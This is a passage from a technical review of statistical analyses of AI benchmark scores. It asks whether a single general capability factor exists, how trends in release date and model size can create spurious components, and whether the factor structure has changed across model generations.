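The remainder includes both random noise and real differences between models that belong to all the same groups, so noise probably accounts for at most about a quarter of the variance that can affect a ranking on one benchmark. Many groups are very small, so the exact split of the variance is uncertain. Averaging over six benchmarks cancels much of the instability. If the remainders on different benchmarks are independent, about 85% of the variance in the averages comes from differences that hold across benchmarks.

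Hardy and colleagues find that contributors explain about 9% of the variance, more than architecture (4%) or deployment type (2%). They say this 9% isn't random, since contributors differ in their training data, computing power and methods. It is a problem only for someone who wants to compare architectures.

The ranking was much less stable at the very top than overall. When the researchers ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average, 83% of pairs stayed in the same order and about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one remained there. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard, but noise is only part of the explanation. The general factor leaves out benchmark-specific skills by design, so a model that is exceptionally good at following instructions would drop even if its scores contained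 no error. The estimates also took each model's size into account, which pulls each estimate towards the typical value for models of that size.

### What would justify a name?

Naming a factor is a judgement. Burnham and his colleague interpreted the same loadings differently, and a different rotation would have changed the loadings.

A factor's name can badly misdescribe what it measures. Hardy and colleagues cite a study by Felipe Maia Polo and co-authors in which a factor labelled general knowledge mattered eight times as much for WinoGrande as for MMLU-Pro. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, while MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge.

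Benchmark names can also mislead. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both test models on rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers. The two benchmarks' rankings of ten models agreed only weakly, with a τ of 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero. The benchmarks used different rules for extracting and scoring answers, which may explain much of the disagreement.

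Yet in the same study, one component explained 95% of the variance in accuracy across tasks and models. If the analysis used tasks as rows and models as columns, that component mostly describes which tasks are hard. It could then explain a very large share of the variance even if the ranking of the models changed from task to task.

The ADeLe Team, researchers who promote an alternative to factor analysis, make a more general objection. Factor analysis finds only abilities that vary among the models in the table. If nearly all models of a generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, no factor will represent it. The team also argues that models can't both have only one to three abilities and be "jagged", meaning excellent on some tasks and poor on others that people find similarly difficult. But their first point explains how both can be true. A weakness that every model shares makes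 all of them jagged without adding a factor, because it creates no differences between them.

To test a factor's name convincingly, researchers would have to write down which new benchmarks should load on the factor, and with which sign, before anyone has seen the new scores. They would then test the models, subtract what the general factor predicts and check whether the residuals correlate with the models' existing scores on the named factor. If Burnham's second component means skill at agentic tasks and weakness in vision, three new agentic benchmarks should correlate with it positively and three new vision benchmarks negatively. All six signs would be correct by chance once in 64 attempts if the benchmarks were independent, and more often if similar benchmarks share errors.

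Rerunning the analysis without the Claude models would be a simple way to choose between Burnham's two names. The component should still appear among other developers' models if it reflects a general contrast between agentic and visual skill, but disappear if it reflects a peculiarity of Claude.

If the first component is general capability, even an unusual benchmark should load on it. Burnham suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something odd and that no model has seen in training. He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, and the well-known benchmarks are a biased sample because benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. The visual puzzles that correlated at only 0.09 with standard benchmarks are one attempt at such a test, but they were tried on only ten models, which is too few to settle the question.

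Instruction following is the best-supported factor name in the leaderboard study. Models submitted with a chat template, the standard conversation layout that usually comes with instruction tuning, scored 1.82 points higher on that factor, on a scale where most models fall within a few points of each other. Using a template made almost no difference to the general knowledge factor. A factor's name is better supported when the factor responds to the relevant kind of training and not to others, but contributors chose their own training methods, so the comparison is not an experiment.

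The ADeLe Team instead names the abilities first. Their method defines 18 of them, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. The team rated 14 benchmarks this way and found that nine measured none of the abilities their designers claimed. The ratings also predicted whether 15 models would succeed on individual new questions, with an average AUC of 0.82 for familiar kinds of task and 0.80 for unfamiliar ones. However, the team reports that the initial choice of abilities matters little, as long as one then builds and checks a predictive model. If several lists of abilities can predict about equally well, good predictions don't show that the names on any one list are right.

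## Could shared growth over time and in scale create the dominant factor?

Newer AI models tend to beat older ones on most benchmarks, and larger models tend to beat smaller ones. Either pattern makes scores correlate across benchmarks, so the first component could mostly reflect each model's release date or size. Economists have a similar problem with data that drift over time, because PCA can find dominant components even among unrelated series.

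### Dominant components from unrelated series

In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus an independent random step. Suppose an analyst generates hundreds of separate random walks, subtracts each one's average and runs PCA. No walk affects any other, so one might expect many small components. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, prove that a few components absorb nearly all the variance instead. The k-th component's share tends to

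6/(π²k²),

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

This happens because random walks move slowly. A typical walk spends long stretches above or below its average. Any such path is a sum of cosine waves. The first wave falls once over the whole period, the second falls and rises again, and later ones oscillate faster. On average, the k-th wave contributes variance in proportion to 1/k², and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, which gives the formula. All the walks are made of the same waves with different random weights, so PCA finds these waves. The component scores look like economic cycles when plotted over time.

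The result requires many series, many dates and a growing number of independent trends. It also assumes that the analyst hasn't standardised the series. For standardised walks, the *Supplement to “Spurious Factor Analysis”* (2021) gives a different formula, which yields shares of about 44%, 18% and 9%. These are lower because the walks that drift furthest tend to follow the first wave most closely, and standardising reduces their weight.

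Series that drift back towards their averages can also produce a large first component. In an example from *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024), with 100 dates and series that lose between 0 and about 10% of their deviation at each step, the first component still carried 38% of the variance. Random walks can enlarge the first component even when they supply little of the variance. In a table of 100 series and 100 dates, where random walks supply only 13% of each series' variance and the rest is noise, the supplement's formulas give a first component of about 10%. The largest component of pure noise would carry about 4%.

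The economist Harald Uhlig came across the effect in 2009, before there was a theory to explain it. To check a study of 245 quarterly economic series, he generated unrelated series that were about as persistent as the real ones. The leading components explained such similar shares of the variance in both sets that he first suspected a coding error. Biologists have the same problem with evolution, which also proceeds by accumulating small steps. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza, notes that five components capture roughly 89% of the variance of a random walk in infinitely many dimensions.

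### Why the usual tests miss it

A scree plot of these components looks convincing because their eigenvalues, in the proportions 1, 1/4 and 1/9, drop steeply and then flatten out. Parallel analysis and the random-matrix threshold don't correct this impression, since they compare the data with tables whose rows are independent, whereas neighbouring dates of a random walk are nearly identical.

*Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (Hamilton, Ma and Xi, 2022, revised August 2026) simulated 100 unrelated series over 100 dates. Half were random walks and half were white noise (independent random values at every date). The first three components explained 22.6%, 9.9% and 5.6% of the variance, or 38% in total. All three exceed the random-matrix threshold of 4% for a table of this shape.

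Hamilton and his co-authors also applied a standard information criterion, which chooses the number of factors by penalising each extra one. It selected at least two factors in every sample, although the true number was zero. The error got worse with more data, as the criterion selected three or more factors in a third of the samples with 100 dates and in all of those with 400.

Testing the residuals can also mislead. Economists use the Dickey–Fuller test to check whether a series wanders like a random walk. Onatski and Wang show that after an analyst removes the spurious factors, the test often indicates that the residuals don't wander. The factors then seem to be the common source of the wandering, but a few slow waves can trace most of any slow path, so the result doesn't show that the series share a source.

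### Differences and forecast errors

Onatski and Wang recommend always comparing results for levels with results for differences, the changes from one date to the next. Differencing a random walk leaves only its independent steps, so the spurious components disappear. Shocks that really hit many series at once still show up. *Beware of Spurious Factors*, a guide for practitioners, describes a less formal check from the same work, plotting the factors beside some known to be spurious to see whether they look alike.

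Analysts can also test the components on data they did not use to find them. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* found that this test gave every component roughly the same variance in a simulated walk that moved equally in 100 directions. When 14 of the directions had more movement than the others, the test also detected this difference.

Differencing works less well for a mixture of series. Someone has to decide which ones need it, and a series that almost wanders looks like a random walk in levels but nothing like a differenced one. Hamilton and colleagues avoid the decision by treating every series the same way. They predict each value from the series' own past, using only values at least h periods old, and run PCA on the forecast errors. For monthly data they suggest h = 24, because errors in two-year forecasts mostly reflect booms and recessions that nobody foresaw.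 On their mixture of random walks and noise, the method gave these results:

| Data | Dates | Share of first three components | Samples where the criterion correctly found no factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 100 | 38.1% | 0% |
| Errors 24 periods ahead | 100 | 28.6% | 1% |
| Errors 1 period ahead | 100 | 11.5% | 100% |
| Levels | 600 | 36.9% | 0% |
| Errors 24 periods ahead | 600 | 13.3% | 79% |
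| Errors 1 period ahead | 600 | 5.6% | 100% |

Long forecasts bring some of the problem back. Consecutive 24-month errors share 23 monthly steps, so the errors wander as well. The method therefore needs about 50 years of monthly data to be reliable. One-month errors don't overlap, but they are more sensitive to extreme months such as those at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Five scores that share only a release date

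Independent random walks are as likely to drift down as up, so about half their loadings on a spurious component would be negative. AI benchmark scores, however, mostly rise together, and their loadings on the first component usually all have the same sign. A shared upward trend is therefore a better model of how a spurious dominant factor could arise in these scores.

Suppose five benchmark scores each equal the model's release date, scaled to have a variance of 1, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Each score then has a variance of 1.25, and each pair of scores has a covariance of 1. Every correlation is therefore 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the first component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 84% of the variance.

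Steady improvement by developers could be the only thing the five skills have in common, even though their equal loadings look like an unusually strong general factor. Among models released on the same day, the scores are uncorrelated, and no component explains more than 20% of the variance.

The result depends heavily on the spread of release dates, and Epoch AI warns about this for benchmarks with wide date ranges. If the models came from a period half as long, the date's variance would fall to 0.25, the correlations to 0.5 and the first component's share to 60%.

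### How much of the factor is model size?

The same arithmetic applies if each score depends on the logarithm of a model's size instead of its release date. Kearns investigated this using models' scores on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks, and measured size by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the subtask. If the subtasks had nothing else in common, no two could correlate at more than about 0.52. Their average correlation was 0.64, so size can't be the only thing they share. When Kearns subtracted the score expected for each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48 and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34.

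Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor in such data is a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the communal variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. To separate the two, Kearns proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

ability = weight × log(parameters) + remainder

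transformed score = sum of (loading × ability) + error.

The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. The transformation is the logit with a correction for guessing.

Kearns compares this model with ordinary factor analysis and with observational scaling laws, a method that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Observational scaling laws first extract principal components from benchmark scores and then describe how those components rise with training compute in each family of models. The methods divide the variance very differently:

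| Method | Where size enters | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis, raw scores | Nowhere | 72%, 16% |
| Factor analysis, transformed scores | Nowhere | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model, transformed scores | As an influence on each ability | 41%, 36%, 14% |
| Observational scaling laws | After PCA has extracted the components | 76% of total variance for the first component, in one typical run |

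The second row undermines Kearns's interpretation. The 72% factor splits up once the scores are transformed, and adding size then changes little. The new factors can also correlate with one another, so a general ability could still underlie them.

Adding size improved two measures that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity, but slightly worsened others, such as the root-mean-square error of approximation (from 0.062 to 0.068). These results show that size helps to predict scores, but not that the general factor is "illusory", as Kearns calls it.

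Kearns also tested how well each method predicts an unfamiliar subtask. He hid each of the 19 subtasks in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to fit how those abilities related to the hidden subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error on the transformed scale was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for observational scaling laws. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about sequences of events. Predictions from size alone had an average error of 3.56, which is further evidence that parameter count leaves much of what the scores have in common unexplained.

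Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, however, because two models with eight billion parameters can differ greatly in how much data they were trained on. Some of the correlation that remains after removing the effect of parameter count may therefore reflect training compute.

### Removing the trend from a table of models

Hamilton's method needs long histories, and no family of AI models has had anything like 100 releases. Researchers have three simpler options.

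An analyst can predict each benchmark's scores from release date, training compute or both, and run PCA on the residuals. This keeps every model for which the information exists, but many developers don't publish their training compute. Adjusting for date leaves in the gap between large and small models released together, while adjusting for compute leaves in the effect of better training methods.

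Scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, so a straight line fitted to them will be too high in some periods and too low in others. If several benchmarks level off at about the same time, these errors will be correlated across benchmarks and create a new spurious component. The logit transform reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Analysing **changes between successive models of one family** is the closest equivalent to differencing. It removes anything that stays constant within a family, such as a developer's habit of training heavily on code. However, it loses one row per family, and it doubles the noise variance because each change contains the errors of two scores. Gaps between releases also vary, and a model released after two years will usually show larger gains on everything than one released after three months. Unless the analyst adjusts for the gap, release dates will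 again produce a common factor.

Differencing can also hide a real ability that persists within families. Suppose that, after removing the trend, ability and noise each account for half the variance of five scores. The scores then correlate at 0.5, and the first component explains 60% of the variance. If ability correlates at 0.8 between successive models in a family, the changes in scores correlate at only 0.17, and the first component's share drops to 33%.

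Comparing only models released within, say, six months limits the effect of growth over time without assuming anything about the shape of the trend. Developers also tend to report similar benchmarks at any given time, so the table should have fewer gaps, but it will have few rows. With 20 benchmarks and 15 models, the first component could explain about 23% of the variance by chance. A narrow window also doesn't control for scale, since developers often release small and large models together. Restricting the table to models of similar size would solve that problem but leave even fewer rows.

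### What if one ability drives the trend?

If AI models have improved because a single underlying ability has grown, removing the trend removes that ability too. The five-score example shows why this is hard to get around. Each row of the table below describes a different cause, but the scores have the same correlations of 0.8 before detrending:

| What produces the scores | First share before removing date | First share after |
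|---|---|---|
| Five separate skills that all rise with date | 84% | 20% |
| One ability that depends only on date | 84% | 20% |
| One ability, with three quarters of its variance due to date | 84% | 60% |

The first two rows are identical, so no analysis of the scores and dates could tell them apart. In the third row, models released on the same day differ in ability, and those differences remain.

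The same objection applies to size. If larger models score better because they reason better, subtracting the effect of size removes part of what the benchmarks are meant to measure. Kearns's structured model avoids this by leaving the effect of size in the abilities, but it therefore can't show how much general ability exists apart from size.

Detrending therefore gives a range for how much of each score's original variance a common ability explains. In the third row, the share is 20% if separate skills produced all the growth over time, and 80% if the common ability produced all of it. In the first two rows, the range is 0% to 80%. Real data can narrow the range. In an analysis by Krakauer, the first component explained 90% of the variance before detrending and 77% after, so a shared trend is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

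Uneven progress could provide further evidence about whether AI scores share a real common trend, but perfectly smooth progress would not. In another simulation by Hamilton and colleagues, half the series followed one real common trend that moved in random steps. PCA on the levels correctly found a single factor in every sample. With 100 dates, that factor explained 46% of the variance in levels and 40% in the 24-period forecast errors, because the unexpected steps hit all those series at once. If AI progress has similar jumps, a new model that beats its expected mathematics score should also beat its expected scores in reading and coding.

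## Have the factors stayed the same across model generations?

A common factor that remains after a trend is removed can still change form from one generation of models to the next. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that a single general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and has weakened since, as developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each of his periods contains only three to eight models, which is too few to establish a decline. Larger tables from 2026 still have one dominant factor, but they pool models of different ages, so they can't show whether its composition has changed.

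### What has to stay the same

If a factor is stable, an analyst who studies each generation separately should find about the same number of factors, with about the same loadings. The benchmarks also have to keep their meaning. Psychologists speak of measurement invariance when a test relates to the underlying factor in the same way in every group. For one factor, the relation is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error,

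and invariance requires the same intercept and loading in every generation.

Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of 40 points and a loading of 10, so a model with an ability of 1 should score 50. If newer models have seen some of the questions in training, their intercept might rise to 50, and a new model with the same ability would score 60. Correlations within each generation would stay the same, so PCA on one generation at a time would not reveal the shift. PCA on the pooled table would count the extra ten points as ability.

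*Position* (2025), a paper arguing against using human tests on AI, warns that invariance can't be assumed even between two language models. Developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data, so the same MMLU score may not mean the same thing for both.

Researchers can test for invariance one question at a time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared each question's difficulty in English with that in other languages, after correcting for overall differences between the languages. Difficulty differed significantly for 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and for 32% of those in MMLU. Averaged over all the questions, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty.

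The same method would work for comparing model generations instead of languages. A leaked question would become easier for newer models by more than the other questions would. However, the correction for overall differences assumes that most questions have not changed. If a whole benchmark leaked, the gain would look like higher ability.

### How saturation changes the tests

Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once all the leading models do well on it. In Krakauer's table, many models released after 2024 have no scores on HellaSwag, ARC or WinoGrande, three older tests of common sense and school science. The earliest models have no scores on GPQA or MMLU-Pro, which did not exist yet. Because the tests change along with the models, the first component may summarise different skills in different years.

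Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. Their saturation index is

exp(−R²),

where R is the result of the division. The index is close to 1 when noise could easily explain the gap. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks and at least 0.9 for 14 of them. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but that difference was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so.

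The number of saturated benchmarks depends on how the standard error is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test with n questions had only √n. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%, the test's saturation index is 0.93 by their method but 0.24 with the ordinary standard error. When they used the ordinary version on all 60 benchmarks, the ranking hardly changed, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band of their five-band scale. Many benchmarks clearly do not separate the leading models well, but the estimate that nearly half are saturated is not firm.

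Saturation can also make a benchmark's loading appear to change before the benchmark drops out. On the S-shaped curve of item response theory, a small gain in ability raises a score of 90% only 36% as much as it raises a score of 50%, and a score of 97% only 12% as much. In a linear factor model, the benchmark's loading would therefore fall by almost two thirds as the average score rose from 50% to 90%, even if every question still measured the same thing.

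Some benchmarks change while keeping their names. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that the Open LLM Leaderboard had used three versions of the program that marks its MATH questions, depending on when a model was submitted. He therefore left MATH out when he compared older and newer models. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's warning that scores on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software projects, increasingly reflect whether a model saw those projects in training.

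Because benchmarks are replaced over time, Epoch AI links those that have some models in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how this places old and new models on one scale, even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmark. The method is useful for tracking long trends, but it assumes that a single scale applies throughout, so it can't show whether the factor behind the scale has changed.

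### Krakauer's four periods

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to the leading models of December 2025. His table has 14 benchmarks, with 246 of its 546 cells filled, or 45% (he gives 42%). PCA needs complete rows, so he worked mainly with two smaller tables. One has 22 models and four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). The other has 19 models and adds GPQA Diamond.

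In the table of 19 models, the first component explains 90% of the variance, with nearly equal weights of 0.44 to 0.46. To see whether this had changed, Krakauer divided the models into four periods and ran PCA on the four benchmarks within each one:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First share | Second eigenvalue, as published | Second eigenvalue, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
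| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The last column corrects what looks like a scaling error. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix for four benchmarks must add up to 4, but the published ones appear to add up to 4N/(N − 1), where N is the number of models. This would happen if the software divided by N when standardising the scores and by N − 1 when calculating the correlations. Krakauer's appendix gives the corrected values for the two middle periods. The error doesn't affect the shares, but it matters for Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. He reports that the second component passes in the first and last periods, but after rescaling it passes only in the last.

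The first and last periods contain too few models to establish a trend. Three models allow only two components, so the first must explain at least half the variance, and with four models it must explain at least a third. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would still explain about 72% of the variance on average with three models and about 60% with four. The observed 79% and 64% are only slightly higher.

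This leaves the drop from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods, which had eight and seven models. Krakauer compared both periods with shuffled data and found that the first component was far larger than chance would produce. That shows a common factor existed in each period, but not that it was weaker in the second. With eight models, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.98. With seven, a correlation of 0.73 has an interval from about −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging the correlations over six pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only a little, because all six come from the same few models.

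Krakauer calls his statistical conclusions provisional because the samples are small, and notes that parallel analysis can't be applied to the last period. In the seven analyses where he could use it, it never supported a second component. He describes the second factor of the reasoning era as "suggestive". When he repeated the comparison with five benchmarks and seven models per period, he found a fall from 92% to 77%. He calls this fall "real architectural divergence", but the data don't support that.

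### Adding one model at a time

Krakauer also added the models in order of release and repeated the PCA after each one. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance stayed above 90% throughout. It peaked at 95.5% when Claude 3 Opus (early 2024) was added and ended at 93.3%. The second component's share grew from 3.1% to 3.9%.

A test for a change in the average share put the break in early 2024 with a p-value of 0.004, but this p-value is uninformative. The test assumes that the values would be in random order if nothing had changed, whereas each table contains all the models in the previous one plus one more, so neighbouring values are bound to be similar. Krakauer mentions this overlap as a caveat.

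One paper reports that the effective dimension on five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived. But its published eigenvalues for all 19 models give 1.24, and the paper uses 1.23 elsewhere, so by those figures there was no rise.

Krakauer measured the angle between the component's weights before and after each model was added, to see whether its make-up had changed. The largest rotation was 0.57 degrees with four benchmarks and 6.4 degrees with five, which occurred when DeepSeek V3 was added. He calls the larger rotation "the Great Rotation" and suggests that being generally intelligent now means something different for a model.

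A rotation of 6.4 degrees is small, equivalent to 0.99 on Pelger and Xiong's statistic, which is 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. In the earlier ten-asset example, doubling half the loadings gave 0.90, a rotation of 18 degrees. If the five weights start equal at 0.45, a rotation of 6.4 degrees moves each one by about 0.05.

The rotation also comes mostly from one model. Krakauer removed each of the 19 models in turn and found that removing DeepSeek V3, an ordinary chat model, rotated the component the most, by 5.6 degrees. Removing GPT-4, from 2023, had the next largest effect, at 3.4 degrees. Removing the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 rotated the component by only 3.2 degrees.

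Krakauer also argues that HumanEval's weight fell to 0.20 while benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed near 0.45, and attributes this to models handing procedural work to tools. But the 0.20 figure comes from a different table, which adds MMLU-Pro and covers only nine models. Changing both the tests and the models could easily change a weight without any change over time.

These small rotations don't prove that the loadings are stable, either. At the end of the four-benchmark analysis, 18 of the 22 models come from the first three periods, so the component would rotate little even if the last four models followed a different pattern.

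### What remains after removing the general factor

After removing the first component from the five-benchmark table, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade off one skill against another, such as knowledge against coding.

Negative residual correlations are what the arithmetic of PCA produces, however. If K benchmarks are equally correlated and the analyst removes the first component, the residuals of each model must add up to zero. A model that is above its expected level on one benchmark must be below it on others, and every pair of residuals correlates at

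−1/(K − 1).

For five benchmarks that is −0.25, almost exactly the average Krakauer found. An average this negative would appear even if improving at one skill never made a model worse at another.

The positive correlations are more interesting because they go against this tendency. The residual correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster. The pairs could reflect related skills, but they could equally reflect difficulty, since MATH and GPQA Diamond were the harder tests and older models did badly on both.

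The reasoning cluster seemed to disappear between the two middle periods, when its residual correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13. With only seven models in each period and ten pairs of benchmarks, one change of this size could be due to chance. On four benchmarks, four of the six residual correlations kept the same sign. Krakauer takes this as evidence of a lasting structure, but all four were negative, and the expected residual correlation with four benchmarks is −0.33 even without such a structure.

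### After adjusting for release date

Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and ran PCA on the residuals. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. The average yearly gain ranged from 9 points on MMLU to 34 on MATH.

| Table | Models | First share before | First share after | Average correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
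| Five benchmarks | 19 | 90% | 77% | 0.71 |
| Four benchmarks | 22 | 93% | 81% | 0.75 |

All the correlations remained positive, and parallel analysis again kept one component. So models that were good for their date on one benchmark were usually good for their date on the others.

Krakauer also uses the result to support his claim of a decline. The adjusted share of 77% equals the share he found within the period from April to September 2024, and he concludes that the whole field is now at the level of that period. He reasons that a single period is too short for a trend to matter. But the same reasoning applies to the preceding period, where the share was 92%, and the adjusted share doesn't match that. The adjusted table also includes models from every period, so it can't describe the current state of the field.

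### When the models are closer in ability

Even a real drop in the correlations would not show that the loadings had changed, because correlations also fall when an analyst compares only models of similar ability. Statisticians call this range restriction.

If two benchmarks have equal loadings and the noise stays the same, the new correlation is

u²r / (u²r + 1 − r),

where r is the old correlation and u is the new standard deviation of ability divided by the old one. Halving the spread of ability lowers a correlation of 0.90 to 0.69. To get from 0.90 to 0.73, the averages in Krakauer's two middle periods, the spread would have to fall by 45%. With four benchmarks, that alone would reduce the first component's share from 92% to 80%, the whole of the drop he observed.

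A fall of that size is plausible. The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. The earlier period included models as far apart as Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, and GPT-4, which was 58% of the way from the weakest to the strongest on Krakauer's scale. Average scores had also risen from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for models to differ.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) contains a small example of the same effect. All the models scored 90–95% on the chat part of a test, and those scores correlated relatively weakly with every other benchmark.

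The choice of models can reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared scores on MATH with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories. Across 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the two correlated at about 0.5. Among 188 better-known models on the same leaderboard, they correlated at −0.64. Differences in model size account for much of the reversal, although the correlation among the 188 models stayed negative after adjusting for size. A comparison between two generations could show a similar reversal simply because it included different kinds of models from each.

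### Newer and larger tables

If the general factor had split up when reasoning models arrived, tables of more recent models should contain a strong second factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked at a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The snapshot had 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks Zhu chose. A single company ran all the tests in the same way.

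The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor because the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the 1.57 needed. This is much stronger evidence about recent models than Krakauer's last period of four. It also fits the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found with 156 models, though their scores came from the same company, so the two results aren't independent.

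Zhu and Krakauer used different benchmarks, so their two shares aren't comparable and Zhu's result doesn't show that the factor is as strong as it was in 2023. The leaderboard also mixes stronger and weaker models from different dates, which favours a large first component. When Zhu adjusted for release date in a three-factor analysis, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

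One factor describes these models well, but perhaps not completely. Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and office work from the other benchmarks. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in held-out configurations, and three factors explained 81%. The gain disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall.

Two findings suggest that relations between benchmarks carry over from older models to newer ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found in BenchPress that two components also worked best for later models. Smola used correlations among older models to choose small sets of benchmarks, then used those sets to predict newer models' other scores. His preferred method remained among the best, but only compared with other ways of choosing benchmarks. He leaves open how quickly a chosen set goes out of date.

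Sha and Zhao come closer to a direct comparison, although they mainly compare models by strength rather than date. They sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by average score and calculated the effective dimension of six benchmarks in groups of 500. The effective dimension fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest the rise could mean that developers of top models specialise in different ways. But the groups are a poor guide to how general the models' abilities are, because models in the same group have similar averages, so a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others.

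They also studied 134 AI agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in order of submission. The average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, and the effective dimension fell by 28%. It did not fall on 70 tasks where the variation between agents had hardly changed. At least part of the fall therefore came from tasks becoming too easy rather than from a change in the underlying structure.

### Two benchmarks and ten developers

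Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, followed the relation between just two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. He used published scores for 34 models from ten developers, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The scores correlated at 0.72, and the line that fitted them best was

GPQA score = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench score.

The relation between SWE-bench and GPQA scores seemed to differ between developers. For each extra point on SWE-bench, Google's models gained 1.15 points on GPQA and DeepSeek's gained 0.23. Amin treats these slopes as a sign of how efficiently each developer's training improves both skills together. If the slopes were reliable, they would suggest that the two benchmarks don't measure a common ability in the same way for every developer.

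The slopes depend on very few models. Google's slope comes from five models and DeepSeek's from four. Leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash reduces Google's slope from 1.15 to 0.57. Developers also report most of the scores themselves, using their own test settings.

The study provides even less evidence about change over time. Amin counts only five models from before 2025, all with SWE-bench scores between 17% and 49%, and concludes that they can't show whether the relation existed then. The five best SWE-bench scores were within 1.3 points of each other, so the benchmark could hardly separate the leading models. Two benchmarks are also too few to test how many factors there are.

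### Did reasoning models cause a break?

Reasoning models could have changed which benchmark scores correlate with each other. If writing out a long chain of reasoning helps with mathematics but not with recalling facts, mathematics and knowledge scores should have become less correlated once some models could reason this way and others couldn't.

Reasoning effort may change how benchmark scores relate to each other. Amin reports GPT-5.4's scores at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher level, its GPQA score rose by 7.8 points relative to what its SWE-bench score would predict. The model's weights were identical, so training can't explain the difference. However, this is only one model, and Amin's line for predicting GPQA from SWE-bench has a typical error of 8.2 points.

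The best candidate for a change in the factors is in Sha and Zhao's SWE-bench data. The second component explained only 7% of the variance, but it separated agents from before and after 2025 with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect. Pooling two periods with different loadings creates this kind of extra component. Sha and Zhao think the newer agents navigate software projects differently. Alternatively, newer models may have seen more of the projects in training, which would help on some tasks and not others. The component could also reflect difficulty, if older agents differed mainly on easy tasks and newer ones mainly on hard tasks.

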